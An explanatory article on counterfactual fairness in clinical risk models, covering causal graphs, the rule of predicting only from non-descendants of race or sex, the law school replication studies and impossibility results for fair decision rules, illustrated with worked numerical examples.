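# Counterfactual fairness and the restriction of clinical models to non-descendants of race or sex

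## Causal graphs, counterfactuals and fairness in clinical prediction

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race, sex or other protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for decisions such as lending, insurance and policing, and researchers have since considered it for medicine. The simplest way to meet it is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not influence. This is hard in medicine because race and sex can influence much of what is in a patient's record.

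A protected attribute, usually written as A, is a characteristic on which a prediction should not unfairly depend. Which characteristics deserve protection is a social and legal question, and Kusner and colleagues take the answer as given.

### Risk models and the records behind them

A clinical risk model takes facts about a patient and returns a probability. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets reporting standards for such models. It distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of a later event. The Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for fractures are prognostic. Doctors use the results to decide whom to refer, test or treat. In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States reported using predictive AI within their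 record systems.

Some clinical models are short formulas with a handful of inputs, while others use the patient's whole chart. In *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues describe one of the largest of the latter, from the American health-software company Epic Systems. The model represents a patient's history as a sequence of events (diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure readings, prescriptions, procedures) and simulates how the sequence might continue. The records come from Cosmos, a database that pools the charts of health systems using Epic's software. According to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters by August 2025.

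Data like these are observational. They come from ordinary care, where no experimenter decided who would see a doctor or have a test, so they reflect the habits and failings of the health system. In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) describe several ways that disparities enter the data. Unequal exposure to things like environmental toxins changes people's health before they reach a clinic. At the clinic, a clinician's implicit bias can lower the quality of their care. People who lack access to the health system, or do not trust it, also use it less and have less complete records, in which an undetected disease looks the same as no disease.

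Even common conditions often go undiagnosed. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension have no diagnosis. A model trained on health records with missed cases underestimates risk. This would affect all groups alike if doctors missed cases at the same rate in each, but sex, ethnicity and income can affect how often a person gets tested, and the model then underestimates risk more for some groups than others.

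In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared Black and White patients in emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan, matched on age, sex, complaint and urgency score. White patients were more likely to get a complete blood count, by 1.7 percentage points in Boston and 2.0 in Ann Arbor. Black patients were more likely to be tested for troponin, a marker of heart damage, by about 2 points at both hospitals. These differences are small, and the study could not examine why doctors ordered the tests. The differences matter because developers often count untested patients as not having the disease, which makes a gap in testing look like a gap in health.

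Sometimes a model is biased because of the outcome it is trained to predict. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes a model that predicted the cost of patients' care. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health reduced the model's racial bias by 84%, with the same inputs and architecture. Hospital admission has a similar weakness. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, a study of Dutch records, acknowledges that admissions may misrepresent patients' underlying need, since the data did not include access to care. *Medical world models* (2026) also notes that what is recorded about a patient's future does not depend only on biology.

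### AUROC and calibration

Two properties of a risk model come up constantly in this literature, and a model can have one without the other.

The first is discrimination, in the statistical sense of telling patients apart. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Curiosity's AUROCs range from 0.742 for new asthma in one group of children to 0.942 for one of its tasks of predicting death.

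A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the outcome. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, using a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then get a risk below 1%, and advice against the more extensive operation.

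A model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for one group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated a population in which one group was tested less often than the rest. A standard model built on the resulting records had an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.34 in that group, meaning the group would have had about a third more diagnoses than the model predicted if it had been tested as often as everyone else. Nagarathnam and colleagues list local calibration and performance across patient subgroups among the checks still to be done for Curiosity.

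### Causal graphs

Neither measure shows why a group's predictions are high or low. To study this, researchers use the structural causal model, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The model has one equation for each variable, which gives that variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background variables. These background variables are labeled U, and nothing else in the model causes them.

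The equations can be drawn as a directed graph, with an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. The arrows must not form a loop. An invented example has five variables: race, neighbourhood, age, a blood test for cholesterol, and heart disease. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood depend on race. Neighbourhood affects cholesterol through the food on sale there, and heart disease through air quality. Age raises both cholesterol and the risk of heart disease, and cholesterol contributes to heart disease.

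| Variable | Its direct causes in the graph | Its relation to race |
|---|---|---|
| Race (A) | none | the protected attribute |
| Neighbourhood | race | descendant and mediator |
| Cholesterol | neighbourhood, age | descendant and mediator |
| Age | none | non-descendant |
| Heart disease | neighbourhood, cholesterol, age | descendant and outcome |

A descendant of race, or downstream variable, is any variable that can be reached from race by following the arrows. Cholesterol is a descendant, although no arrow runs directly from race to it. Age is a non-descendant because no chain of arrows leads from race to it. Neighbourhood and cholesterol are also mediators, since they lie on a causal path between race and the outcome. Some scholars dispute that race can be a cause in this sense.

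Age, by contrast, is a confounder because it affects both cholesterol and heart disease. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, warn that a confounder can make it look as though one variable caused another. Older patients would tend to have both high cholesterol and heart disease even if cholesterol were harmless.

Common causes also explain how a variable can be correlated with race without being a descendant of it. In the graph as it stands, age and race are unrelated. But in the Boston emergency department that Chang and colleagues studied, the median age was 46 for Black patients and 55 for White patients, and the gap in Ann Arbor was also nine years. Race does not affect a person's date of birth. Suppose, however, that migration had brought young families of one race to a city whose older residents were mostly of another. That history would affect both the city's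 racial make-up and the ages of the people in each group. Adding it to the graph, with one arrow to race and one to age, makes the two correlated. Age remains a non-descendant of race because no path along the arrows leads from race to age.

Selection can produce the same pattern. Carey and Wu use the term "collider" for a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at cases with a particular value of the collider can create a correlation between the two variables that influence it. If race and age both affect who goes to an emergency department, the two may be correlated among emergency patients even if the correlation is weaker or absent in the city as a whole. Chang and colleagues did not try to explain the age gap, and either mechanism could contribute to it. Whatever the cause, a model with age as its only input would give White patients a higher average risk of heart disease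 than Black patients, even though race does not influence age.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

In this framework, an intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. This removes the arrows into that variable, and the remaining equations determine the values of everything downstream. Pearl's notation for setting cholesterol C to the value c is do(C = c).

Setting a variable differs from merely observing it, and Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, use three linear equations to show the difference. The same algebra works for the heart-disease example if neighbourhood is left out. Put age G, cholesterol C and a heart-disease score D on scales where the average is zero, and let

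C = G + U₁ and D = C + G + U₂,

where G, U₁ and U₂ are independent and follow bell curves with variance 1. Patients who happen to have C = 2 are, on average, one unit older than the population, so their average score is 2 + 1 = 3. Now imagine a drug that sets everyone's cholesterol to 2. The average age of the population does not move, and the average score is 2. The extra unit among the observed patients came from their age.

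A counterfactual goes further, because it concerns what would have happened to a particular person had the past been different. Let A be 1 for one racial group and 0 for another, and let X be a blood test result, measured as the difference from a reference value. Suppose that X = 2A + U, and that a patient has A = 1 and X = 5. What would the result have been if A had been 0? Kusner and colleagues answer such questions in three steps, following Pearl.

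1. Abduction infers the background variable from the patient's data. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, the patient's U is 3.
2. Action replaces the equation for A with the value of interest, A = 0.
3. Prediction runs the equations again with the patient's own U. This gives X = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

The patient's result would have been 3. This result describes the same patient because U is held fixed. A real person with A = 0 might have U = 6 and a result of 6, but comparing the patient with that person would mix the effect of A with the effects of their other differences. In realistic models, several combinations of background factors could usually have produced the same record. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over U, so the counterfactual result is also a distribution.

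The calculation is easy, but its answer depends on having the right equation, which we cannot identify from data alone. Suppose that U is symmetrical around zero, so that −3 is as likely as 3. The equation X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U then produces exactly the same spread of test results in each group as the original, and would also do so in any experiment that set A. But for the patient with A = 1 and X = 5, it gives U = −3 and a counterfactual result of −3, where the first equation gave 3. Loftus and colleagues make the general point that models with the same predictions for every intervention can still give different counterfactuals, so a claim about what would have happened to an individual rests on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

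### Fairness criteria that need no causal model

Most definitions of fairness do not use counterfactuals. The simplest, fairness through unawareness, requires that the model not take the protected attribute as an input. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so a model that flags 20% of White patients as high-risk must also flag 20% of Black patients. Equalized odds requires the same false positive and false negative rates in every group, so the chance that a sick patient is missed or a healthy one is flagged does not vary by group.

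Each approach has a known weakness. Race still influences the prediction through neighbourhood and cholesterol after it is deleted from the heart-disease model. Demographic parity, as Loftus and colleagues note, can require a model to treat otherwise similar people differently because they belong to different groups. Equalized odds relies on the recorded outcome being correct. If doctors have been missing heart disease in one group, a model can have equal measured error rates and still repeat their mistakes.

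The criteria also conflict with each other. Calibration across groups means that the same prediction carries the same actual risk in every group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, with 200 sick in the first and 100 in the second. A test that catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups satisfies equalized odds. It flags 240 people in the first group, of whom 160 (67%) are sick, and 170 in the second, of whom 80 (47%) are sick. Flagged patients therefore have a different risk in each group, so the test is not calibrated. Loftus and colleagues cite proofs that equalized odds and calibration cannot both hold except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of the outcome in every group.

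Demographic parity and equalized odds do not account for how a difference between groups arose. If heart-disease predictions are higher for one group, both criteria treat the gap the same way whether it comes from segregated housing or from the group being nine years older on average.

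## Counterfactual fairness and the rule of using only non-descendants

Counterfactual fairness is an attempt to take the origin of group differences into account. Kusner and colleagues start from a structural causal model that contains the protected attribute A, the other recorded facts about a person (X) and the background variables U. There is also an outcome Y, which may itself reflect past discrimination, and a prediction of that outcome, Ŷ. In the notation of Loftus and colleagues, Definition 5 of the 2017 paper calls the prediction counterfactually fair if, for every set of recorded facts x and every attribute value a,

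P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take.

Everything to the right of the bar is evidence about one person, and it is the same on both sides of the equation. Abduction uses this evidence to infer which values of U are plausible for that person. Ŷ(a, U) is the prediction they receive with their actual attribute. Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction they would have received if A had been a′ and everything downstream of A had changed accordingly, with U held fixed. Counterfactual fairness requires the two predictions to have the same distribution.

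In the earlier example, the patient's blood test follows X = 2A + U, with A = 1 and X = 5, so U = 3. A model that uses the test result as its prediction gives 5 but would have given 3 if A had been 0, so it is not counterfactually fair. A model that predicts X − 2A gives 3 whether A is 1 or 0, so it is counterfactually fair, even though it uses both race and a variable that race influences.

A second patient with A = 0 and the same test result of 5 has U = 5, so the fair model predicts 5 for them. The two patients have identical test results but different predictions because of their race, which can look strange. Kusner and colleagues discuss such cases in their supplement and see no contradiction, because the two patients differ in background as well as race.

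The criterion applies to individuals because averages can hide discrimination. Loftus and colleagues give an example in which a yes-or-no prediction depends on race, A, and on a background variable that works like a fair coin. People with heads get a yes only if A = 1, and people with tails get a yes only if A = 0. Half of each group gets a yes. Changing everyone's race would leave that rate at one half but reverse every person's prediction.

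The definition does not require accuracy. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later pointed out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that a coin flip satisfies it. A developer therefore has to look for the most accurate predictor among the fair ones.

### Lemma 1

The most direct way to make a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair is to make it a function of only the non-descendants of A (Kusner and colleagues, Lemma 1).

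The proof follows the three steps of a counterfactual calculation. Let W be a non-descendant of A. We infer U from the person's data before setting A, so U is the same whichever value we set. Replacing the equation for A then leaves the distribution of W unchanged, because the equation for W contains neither A nor anything that A influences. The distribution of any prediction calculated only from non-descendants of A is therefore unchanged too.

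Background variables count as non-descendants because nothing in the model causes them. The non-descendant rule is narrower than the lemma because it allows only the non-descendants that are in the data. In the heart-disease graph, the only such variable is age.

A model that used age alone would be counterfactually fair with respect to race. Its average prediction would still differ between racial groups wherever one group is older, as in the Boston emergency department. Counterfactual fairness therefore differs from demographic parity, although Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are nearly equivalent. They proved that a counterfactually fair predictor has the same distribution in every group, but the proof assumes that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. That assumption fails when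 race and age share a cause.

The equivalence also fails in the other direction, as Silva shows with a more general example. The alternative equation for the blood test, X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U, is a simpler case. If U is symmetrical around zero, X − 2A has the same distribution in both groups. But it is not counterfactually fair, because it equals 3 for the patient with A = 1 and X = 5, and would equal −3 for the same patient if A were 0.

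Lemma 1 gives a sufficient but not necessary condition. Kusner and colleagues note that a predictor may use a descendant of A if the overall influence of A cancels out, as it did in X − 2A under the first equation. They do not expect this to happen in general, and later theorems give conditions under which a fair predictor must use only non-descendants. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, instead rely on the condition not being necessary and build fair predictors from all the recorded variables.

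The rule is attractive because we need to know little to apply it. Predicting X − 2A is fair only if the equation for X is right, whereas to use age we need to know only that race does not influence it. Loftus and colleagues stress that using a non-descendant requires no structural equation. Even a partly known graph can be enough. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) separates the variables that are definitely not descendants from those that might be, and tests predictors built with and without the uncertain ones.

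### The red car

Kusner and colleagues use a car insurance example to show how a predictor can use a descendant fairly. An insurer wants to predict drivers' accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

To put numbers on this, let X be a score for how strongly a driver prefers red cars, and let Y be the driver's accident rate relative to the average. U is aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe. Suppose that

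X = A + U and Y = U,

where A is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and U is independent of A with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

If the insurer leaves race out and runs an ordinary regression of Y on X, the slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, because X and Y share only U. The variance of X is 2, 1 from U and 1 from A. The prediction is therefore X/2. A driver with A = 1 and U = 1 has X = 2 and a predicted rate of 1. If A had been −1, the same driver would have had X = 0 and a predicted rate of 0. Every driver's prediction shifts by 1 when race changes, so one group pays more on average for the same accident record.

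If the insurer includes race, A, in the regression, the coefficients are 1 for X and −1 for A. The prediction is then X − A, which equals U and so does not change when A changes. Including race also reduces the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, from 0.5 to zero.

So leaving race out of a model can create unfairness that was not in the world to begin with. The example also shows a drawback of the non-descendant rule. The insurer has recorded only race and the preference for red cars, and the rule excludes both, so every driver must get the same prediction, with a mean squared error of 1. This is fair, but much less accurate than a regression that is also fair.

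### When the protected attribute affects the outcome

The regression on X and A was fair only because race had no effect on accidents. Race does affect accidents in two other scenarios from the same paper.

In one example, a city predicts arrests (Y) from residents' neighbourhoods (X). Segregation makes neighbourhood depend on race (A), and places with more police produce more arrests, so X causes Y. If X = A + U and Y = U + X, the regression on X and A predicts 2X − A, which matches every outcome exactly. Substituting for X gives A + 2U, so the prediction changes when A changes.

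The other scenario concerns students' success after university. Gender (A) influences their academic record (X) and, through discrimination, also directly affects their later success (Y). With Y = U + A, the regression's prediction is X, which equals A + U, so it again depends on A.

In both examples, the regression reproduces the outcome exactly, and the outcome depends on the protected attribute. A fair predictor must leave out the part of the outcome that depends on that attribute. The best fair predictor is 2U in the policing example and U in the university example. Each has a mean squared error of 1, compared with zero for the unfair regression.

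A perfect prediction can therefore be counterfactually unfair, which Kusner and colleagues accept and consider a strength. They describe a borrower who defaults because a prejudiced employer would not hire someone of their group. The default is real, but it results from people being punished for something outside their control, and Kusner and colleagues do not want the lender's decision to repeat that punishment. In the heart-disease graph, race affects the disease through neighbourhood, so a model that correctly predicted every case would fail the test.

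Silva acknowledges that a business owner who faces prejudice from customers is more likely to default, and that a loan based on a fairer-looking prediction may leave that person in debt. Silva argues that institutions should share the cost of failure, for instance through public or charitable funds, and that lenders can still use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases. This works better for loans than for medicine. If the fair prediction is lower than a patient's real risk, the patient may miss a treatment that would have helped, and it is hard to see how an institution could take on that harm.

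### Three levels of assumptions

A fair predictor can use U, so the main task is to determine what U is. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a predictor, each relying on stronger assumptions than the last.

- **Level 1** uses only the observed non-descendants of A. This is the non-descendant rule. It requires a rough causal ordering of the variables and nothing more.
- **Level 2** adds unobserved variables that, according to expert knowledge, help to cause the observed ones. The developer infers their likely values from a person's record and predicts from those.
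- **Level 3** assumes that each observed variable is a fixed function of its causes plus an error term. Subtracting the function from the observed value gives the error term exactly, and the error terms become the inputs.

Level 3 extracts the most information from the data. For the blood test, it means subtracting 2A from X and keeping the remainder.

The authors also give a general algorithm, FairLearning, which takes a dataset and a complete causal model. For training, it works as follows.

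1. For each person, draw many plausible values of U from the distribution that the causal model implies, given the person's x and a.
2. Replace the person's row in the dataset with one row for each of these values.
3. Fit a predictor of Y whose only inputs are U and the observed non-descendants of A, choosing the parameters that minimise the prediction error.

For a new person, the algorithm infers U from their record in the same way and reports the average prediction over its plausible values.

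The predictor never uses race or its descendants directly, but inferring U requires them. The same blood test result implied a different U for each of the two patients above, so interpreting it requires knowing the patient's race. This is the opposite of fairness through unawareness. Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a way of filtering information, in which a mediator such as cholesterol may contribute what it reveals about a person's background but not what it carries over from race.

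The filter is only as good as the causal model, however. "Counterfactual Fairness" (2017) calls the untestable parts of such models conjectures, which developers should revise as new data arrive. Level 1 avoids most of this reliance on conjecture, but it may leave a model with no inputs, because the paper warns that many problems will have "few, if any, observables which are not descendants of protected demographic factors".

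Rosenblatt and Witter later called cases with usable non-descendants virtually non-existent, and Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) repeat in *FairPFN* that Level 1 rarely applies in practice. These are judgements from experience, since none of the three papers surveyed datasets to count how often the problem arises. In their experiments, Rosenblatt and Witter replaced Level 1 with a model that only omitted the protected attributes. Silva objected strongly because such a model keeps all the descendants that Level 1 removes.

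### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They trained the models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest.

Level 1 left no observed variable to use, because "Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that race and sex influence both earlier grades and LSAT scores.

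The Level 2 model includes an unobserved variable called knowledge, which is assumed to be independent of race and sex. In the model, knowledge, race and sex all affect earlier grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. The model infers each student's knowledge from their scores, allowing for the effects of race and sex, and predicts first-year grades from knowledge alone.

Level 3 had no named latent variable. It predicted each student's earlier grades from race and sex and kept the residual, which is the difference between the student's actual grades and the prediction. It did the same for the LSAT, then used the two residuals to predict first-year grades.

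Kusner and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error. It was 0.873 for the full model with all four inputs and 0.894 for an unaware model without race and sex. The knowledge model had an error of 0.929 and the residual model 0.918, which they describe as a small sacrifice of accuracy.

Whether it is small depends on how much worse a constant guess would do, and their results do not include the error of such a guess. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023) reported that error in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, using 20,412 students from the same survey and treating only race as protected. Rosenblatt and Witter also repeated the study, as did Kim and Kim (2025) in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*. The table gives the errors from all four studies.

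| Inputs to the model | Kusner and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Rosenblatt and Witter | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | not reported | 0.952 | not reported | not reported |
| All, including protected attributes | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.881 | 0.85 |
| All except protected attributes | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.86 |
| Inferred knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.90 |
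| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.918 | not reported | 0.908 | not reported |

In Ma and colleagues' version, the full model improves on a constant guess by 0.056 and the knowledge model by 0.020. The fair predictor thus keeps only about a third of an already modest improvement. Level 1 has no inputs here, so it amounts to a constant guess.

The 2017 study tested fairness as well as accuracy, but on simulated data. It assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted its parameters to the survey and used it to generate two versions of each student, one with their actual race and sex and one with race or sex changed. It then compared the full and unaware models' predictions across the two versions. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted less. Neither shifted much when sex changed, because the fitted Level 2 model contained only a weak effect of sex on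 grades and almost none on the LSAT.

The paper anticipates the objection that its method will obviously do well in simulations that satisfy the method's own assumptions. It replies that researchers usually assess causal methods this way. It argues that an experiment on a new method should mainly test how the method copes with limited data when its assumptions hold, and it leaves robustness to later work. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it does not show whether the predictions would be fair to real law school applicants.

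The Level 3 model assumes that the residuals are independent of race and sex, but there is some evidence that they might not be. Rosenblatt and Witter found that the residuals still differed between groups. For the LSAT, differences that large would arise by chance less than once in 10¹⁷ trials if the groups were alike. Silva responds that a misspecified model is not evidence against the definition. This is true, but an applicant's prediction comes from the model, so the misspecification would still matter to them.

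Ma and colleagues made a similar point with simulated data, for which they knew the true graph. They gave two existing methods for counterfactual fairness a graph with some arrows reversed. Both methods became slightly more accurate and less fair, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the wrong graph.

### What happens when Level 1 has something to use

Kim and Kim applied Level 1 to datasets in which some non-descendants remained. One came from two Portuguese secondary schools and contained final grades for 395 students in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese. Gender was the protected attribute. Kim and Kim used an algorithm to estimate the causal graph from the data, then removed every variable downstream of gender.

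In the mathematics data, the rule excluded ten variables besides gender, including study time, absences, alcohol consumption and the grades from the two earlier marking periods. It kept facts about the parents, such as their education. The distributions of predictions for boys and girls moved much closer together, but the error of a linear regression rose from 2.03 to 4.17. In the Portuguese data, the error rose from 1.20 to 2.82.

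Kim and Kim take the loss as a sign that performance depends heavily on gender, but removing gender alone left the error almost unchanged, at 2.01 for mathematics and 1.19 for Portuguese. Most of the loss probably came from removing the earlier grades, which strongly predict a student's final grade whatever the student's gender. In the estimated graph, gender influenced study time, which influenced the first of those grades, so Kim and Kim had to remove both sets of grades. In the mathematics data, they also dropped variables that the graph did not connect to anything else, which may have added to the loss.

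The rule discards a variable completely even if the protected attribute accounts for only a small part of it. Levels 2 and 3 try to remove only the part that the attribute affects.

Performance fell less in data from the Open University in England, where disability was the protected attribute and the task was to predict a student's final result. Kim and Kim removed only disability and the student's highest level of education. AUROC fell from between 0.65 and 0.72, depending on the type of model, to between 0.62 and 0.65. But by their main measures, the predictions for disabled and other students were hardly closer together than after removing disability alone.

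### Protecting the causes of the attribute

The choice of variables narrows further if we also exclude causes of the protected attribute, A. Definition 5 allows a predictor to use them, because changing A does not change its causes. A model could therefore be counterfactually fair with respect to a person's race and still use their mother's race.

Kusner and colleagues think that if this seems odd, the problem is the list of protected attributes, not the definition. If race is protected, the mother's race should be too. More generally, they expect the protected set to be "closed under ancestral relationships", meaning that it includes every direct or indirect cause of the attributes in it. This property is usually called ancestral closure.

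When an attribute is added to the protected set, the rule excludes its descendants too. If the mother's race is protected, the rule also excludes anything her race influenced by routes other than the child's race, such as her education or the child's birthplace. Closure probably matters less for sex, because few of its causes would appear in a record.

In the heart-disease example, closure can remove age, the last remaining input. The history of migration that made race and age correlated is a cause of both in the graph. If we protect that history, age becomes a descendant of a protected variable, so the rule excludes it along with neighbourhood and cholesterol.

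Some later authors took ancestral closure to be a requirement of counterfactual fairness. Silva has since explained that it "was never a fundamental property", and takes the blame for a confusing paragraph that came from a discussion with reviewers. The developer may leave a cause unprotected for a good reason, and Loftus and colleagues likewise treat this as a judgement about which variables deserve protection. Most people would presumably want to keep age in a model of heart disease. They cannot decide which variables to protect from the graph alone, because its arrows are the same whether or not anyone considers the history behind them unjust.

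## Mathematical results on what the criterion allows and what it costs

Lemma 1 does not settle when a fair predictor can use the protected attribute or its descendants. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that under certain conditions it cannot. They also prove that, for several causal definitions of fairness, a policy that satisfies the definition almost always has an alternative that every decision maker in a broad class would prefer.

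Their main example is college admissions, so they study decisions instead of predictions. A decision rule d takes an applicant's record x, which includes race, and gives the probability d(x) that the college admits them. The rule is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, applicants with that record would have had the same chance of admission had their race been different.

### Theorem 2

Let Z be a part of the record that the protected attribute does not influence, such as age. For any record x in one group and any record x′ with the same Z in another, Theorem 2 assumes a nonzero chance that a person with record x would have had record x′ if they had belonged to the other group. If this holds and the number of possible records is finite, every counterfactually fair decision rule depends on Z alone.

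The proof is an averaging argument. Write X(a′) for the record that a person would have had in group a′. Fairness requires that

d(x) = Σ d(x′) · P(X(a′) = x′ | X = x),

where the sum runs over all the records x′ in group a′. In words, a person's chance of admission must equal the average chance across the records they might have had in the other group. The rest takes four steps.

1. Among all records with a given Z, pick one with the highest chance of admission. Call it x\*, and suppose that it belongs to group a.
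2. By the equation above, d(x\*) is a weighted average of the chances of people in group a′ with the same Z. The theorem's assumption makes every weight positive.
3. None of the values in this average is higher than d(x\*), so the average can equal d(x\*) only if they all do. Everyone in group a′ with this Z therefore has the same chance, d(x\*).
4. Now take anyone else in group a with the same Z. Their chance is also an average of values from group a′, and all of those values are d(x\*). So their chance is d(x\*) too.

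When a risk score is calculated directly from the record, a patient's actual score is a single number, so counterfactual fairness requires every record they could have had to produce that number.

When these conditions hold, the non-descendant rule is the only way to be counterfactually fair. Giving the decision rule access to race does not help, although it did in the red car example.

In the admissions example, the college sees only race and a test score. Race influences the score through educational opportunities, so Z is empty and the college must admit every applicant with the same probability. If the college also records age, and race does not influence age, a fair policy can depend only on age, so two applicants of the same age would have the same chance of admission whatever their test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues call this a largely unintended consequence of the mathematical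 formalism.

### A clinical example

In an invented example, a hospital refers patients to a diabetes prevention programme based on their race, age, body weight and blood sugar. Suppose that race influences weight and blood sugar but not age, and that weight and blood sugar are each either normal or high.

Suppose the hospital's highest referral rate among patients in their fifties is 90%, for patients of one race with high weight and high blood sugar. Had these patients belonged to the other racial group, 40% would have had both problems, 30% only high weight, 20% only high blood sugar, and 10% neither. Counterfactual fairness requires the other group's referral rates for these four combinations, weighted by these percentages, to average 90%.

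Suppose the hospital referred only half of the patients in the second group who had neither problem, and 90% of the others. The average would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, which is too low, and no other rate can make up the difference because 90% is the maximum. So all four rates in the second group must be 90%, and by the last step of the proof, so must every rate in the first group. A lean patient with normal blood sugar gets a referral as often as a heavy patient with high blood sugar. The hospital may refer people in their sixties at a different rate, but within each age group it has to ignore everything it knows about patients' health.

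Nilforoshan and colleagues also use the theory of Markov chains to prove a more general result, which does not require that a change of race could turn any record into any other, an assumption that may seem unrealistic. A chain of smaller changes is enough. Suppose the hospital divides blood sugar into ten bands, and that belonging to the other group would leave a patient in the same band or move them up or down by one. Some patients in band 3 would then have been in band 4, some patients in band 4 of the other group would have been in band 5, and so on. Because these links connect all ten bands, a fair rule must treat every band alike.

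### When the attribute has the same effect on everyone

The result does not hold if changing race would shift every applicant's test score by the same number of points. Each record then has only one counterpart in the other group, so no chain connects it to the rest. If one group's scores are c points lower because of race, the college can set that group's threshold c points lower, and every applicant will get the same decision in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

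In the earlier blood test example, X = 2A + U, changing A shifts X by a fixed amount, which is why X − 2A was a fair predictor. A fixed shift is the simplest case, but informative fair rules can also exist when the counterfactual record can be calculated exactly from the actual one in some other way.

Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact relationships to be rare, because the effect of race on test scores probably varies from person to person. The equations for their simulated applicants show how much depends on this. Each test score is

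T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7u,

where E is educational opportunity, M is academic preparation and u is chance. Belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers both E and M by 1. Without the product EM, this would lower everyone's score by exactly 8 points, and a threshold 8 points lower for that group would be fair. With the product, the effect differs between applicants, and only a lottery is fair.

However, the effect varies little. By these equations, it averages 9 points with a standard deviation of about 2.2, while scores within each group have a standard deviation of 11 to 13. If the college set the threshold 9 points lower for the disadvantaged group, most applicants would get the same decision whichever group they belonged to. Theorem 2 requires exact equality, so it rules this policy out.

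The same four researchers and one other state in a longer article, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), that the spirit of their critique extends to approximate constraints. That may be right for some definitions of fairness, but the averaging argument does not show that an approximately fair rule must be uninformative. A hospital willing to accept small violations could still use blood sugar if it had a good estimate of how race affects blood sugar and the effect was similar for everyone.

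### What this means for Levels 2 and 3

In the simplest version of Level 3, with no other causes involved, using a variable's residual assumes that race shifts the variable by the same amount for everyone. This assumption is the exception to Theorem 2, so the theorem does not apply to Level 3.

If the assumption is wrong, the residual is no longer fair. Suppose that the effect of A on the blood test averages 2, but is 1 for half of patients and 3 for the other half. A patient with A = 1 and a result of 5 has a residual of 3. Had A been 0, the result and the residual would both have been 4 or 2, depending on which half the patient belongs to. The patient's prediction therefore still depends on race, even though the average effect is correct.

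Level 2 has a different problem. Its prediction is an average over the values of U that a person's record makes plausible, so it depends on that record, which would have been different if the person had belonged to another group.

Suppose half of each racial group has a hidden susceptibility to a disease, and a model uses a blood test to estimate the probability that a patient is susceptible. In the first group, the test is positive for 80% of susceptible people and 20% of others. In the second, the rates are 90% and 40%. Assume that anyone in the first group who tests positive would also have tested positive had they belonged to the second.

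A patient in the first group with a positive test has an 80% chance of being susceptible, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If the patient had belonged to the second group, the model's score would have been 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. The patient's actual susceptibility is the same in both cases. The score falls because a positive test is weaker evidence of susceptibility in the second group.

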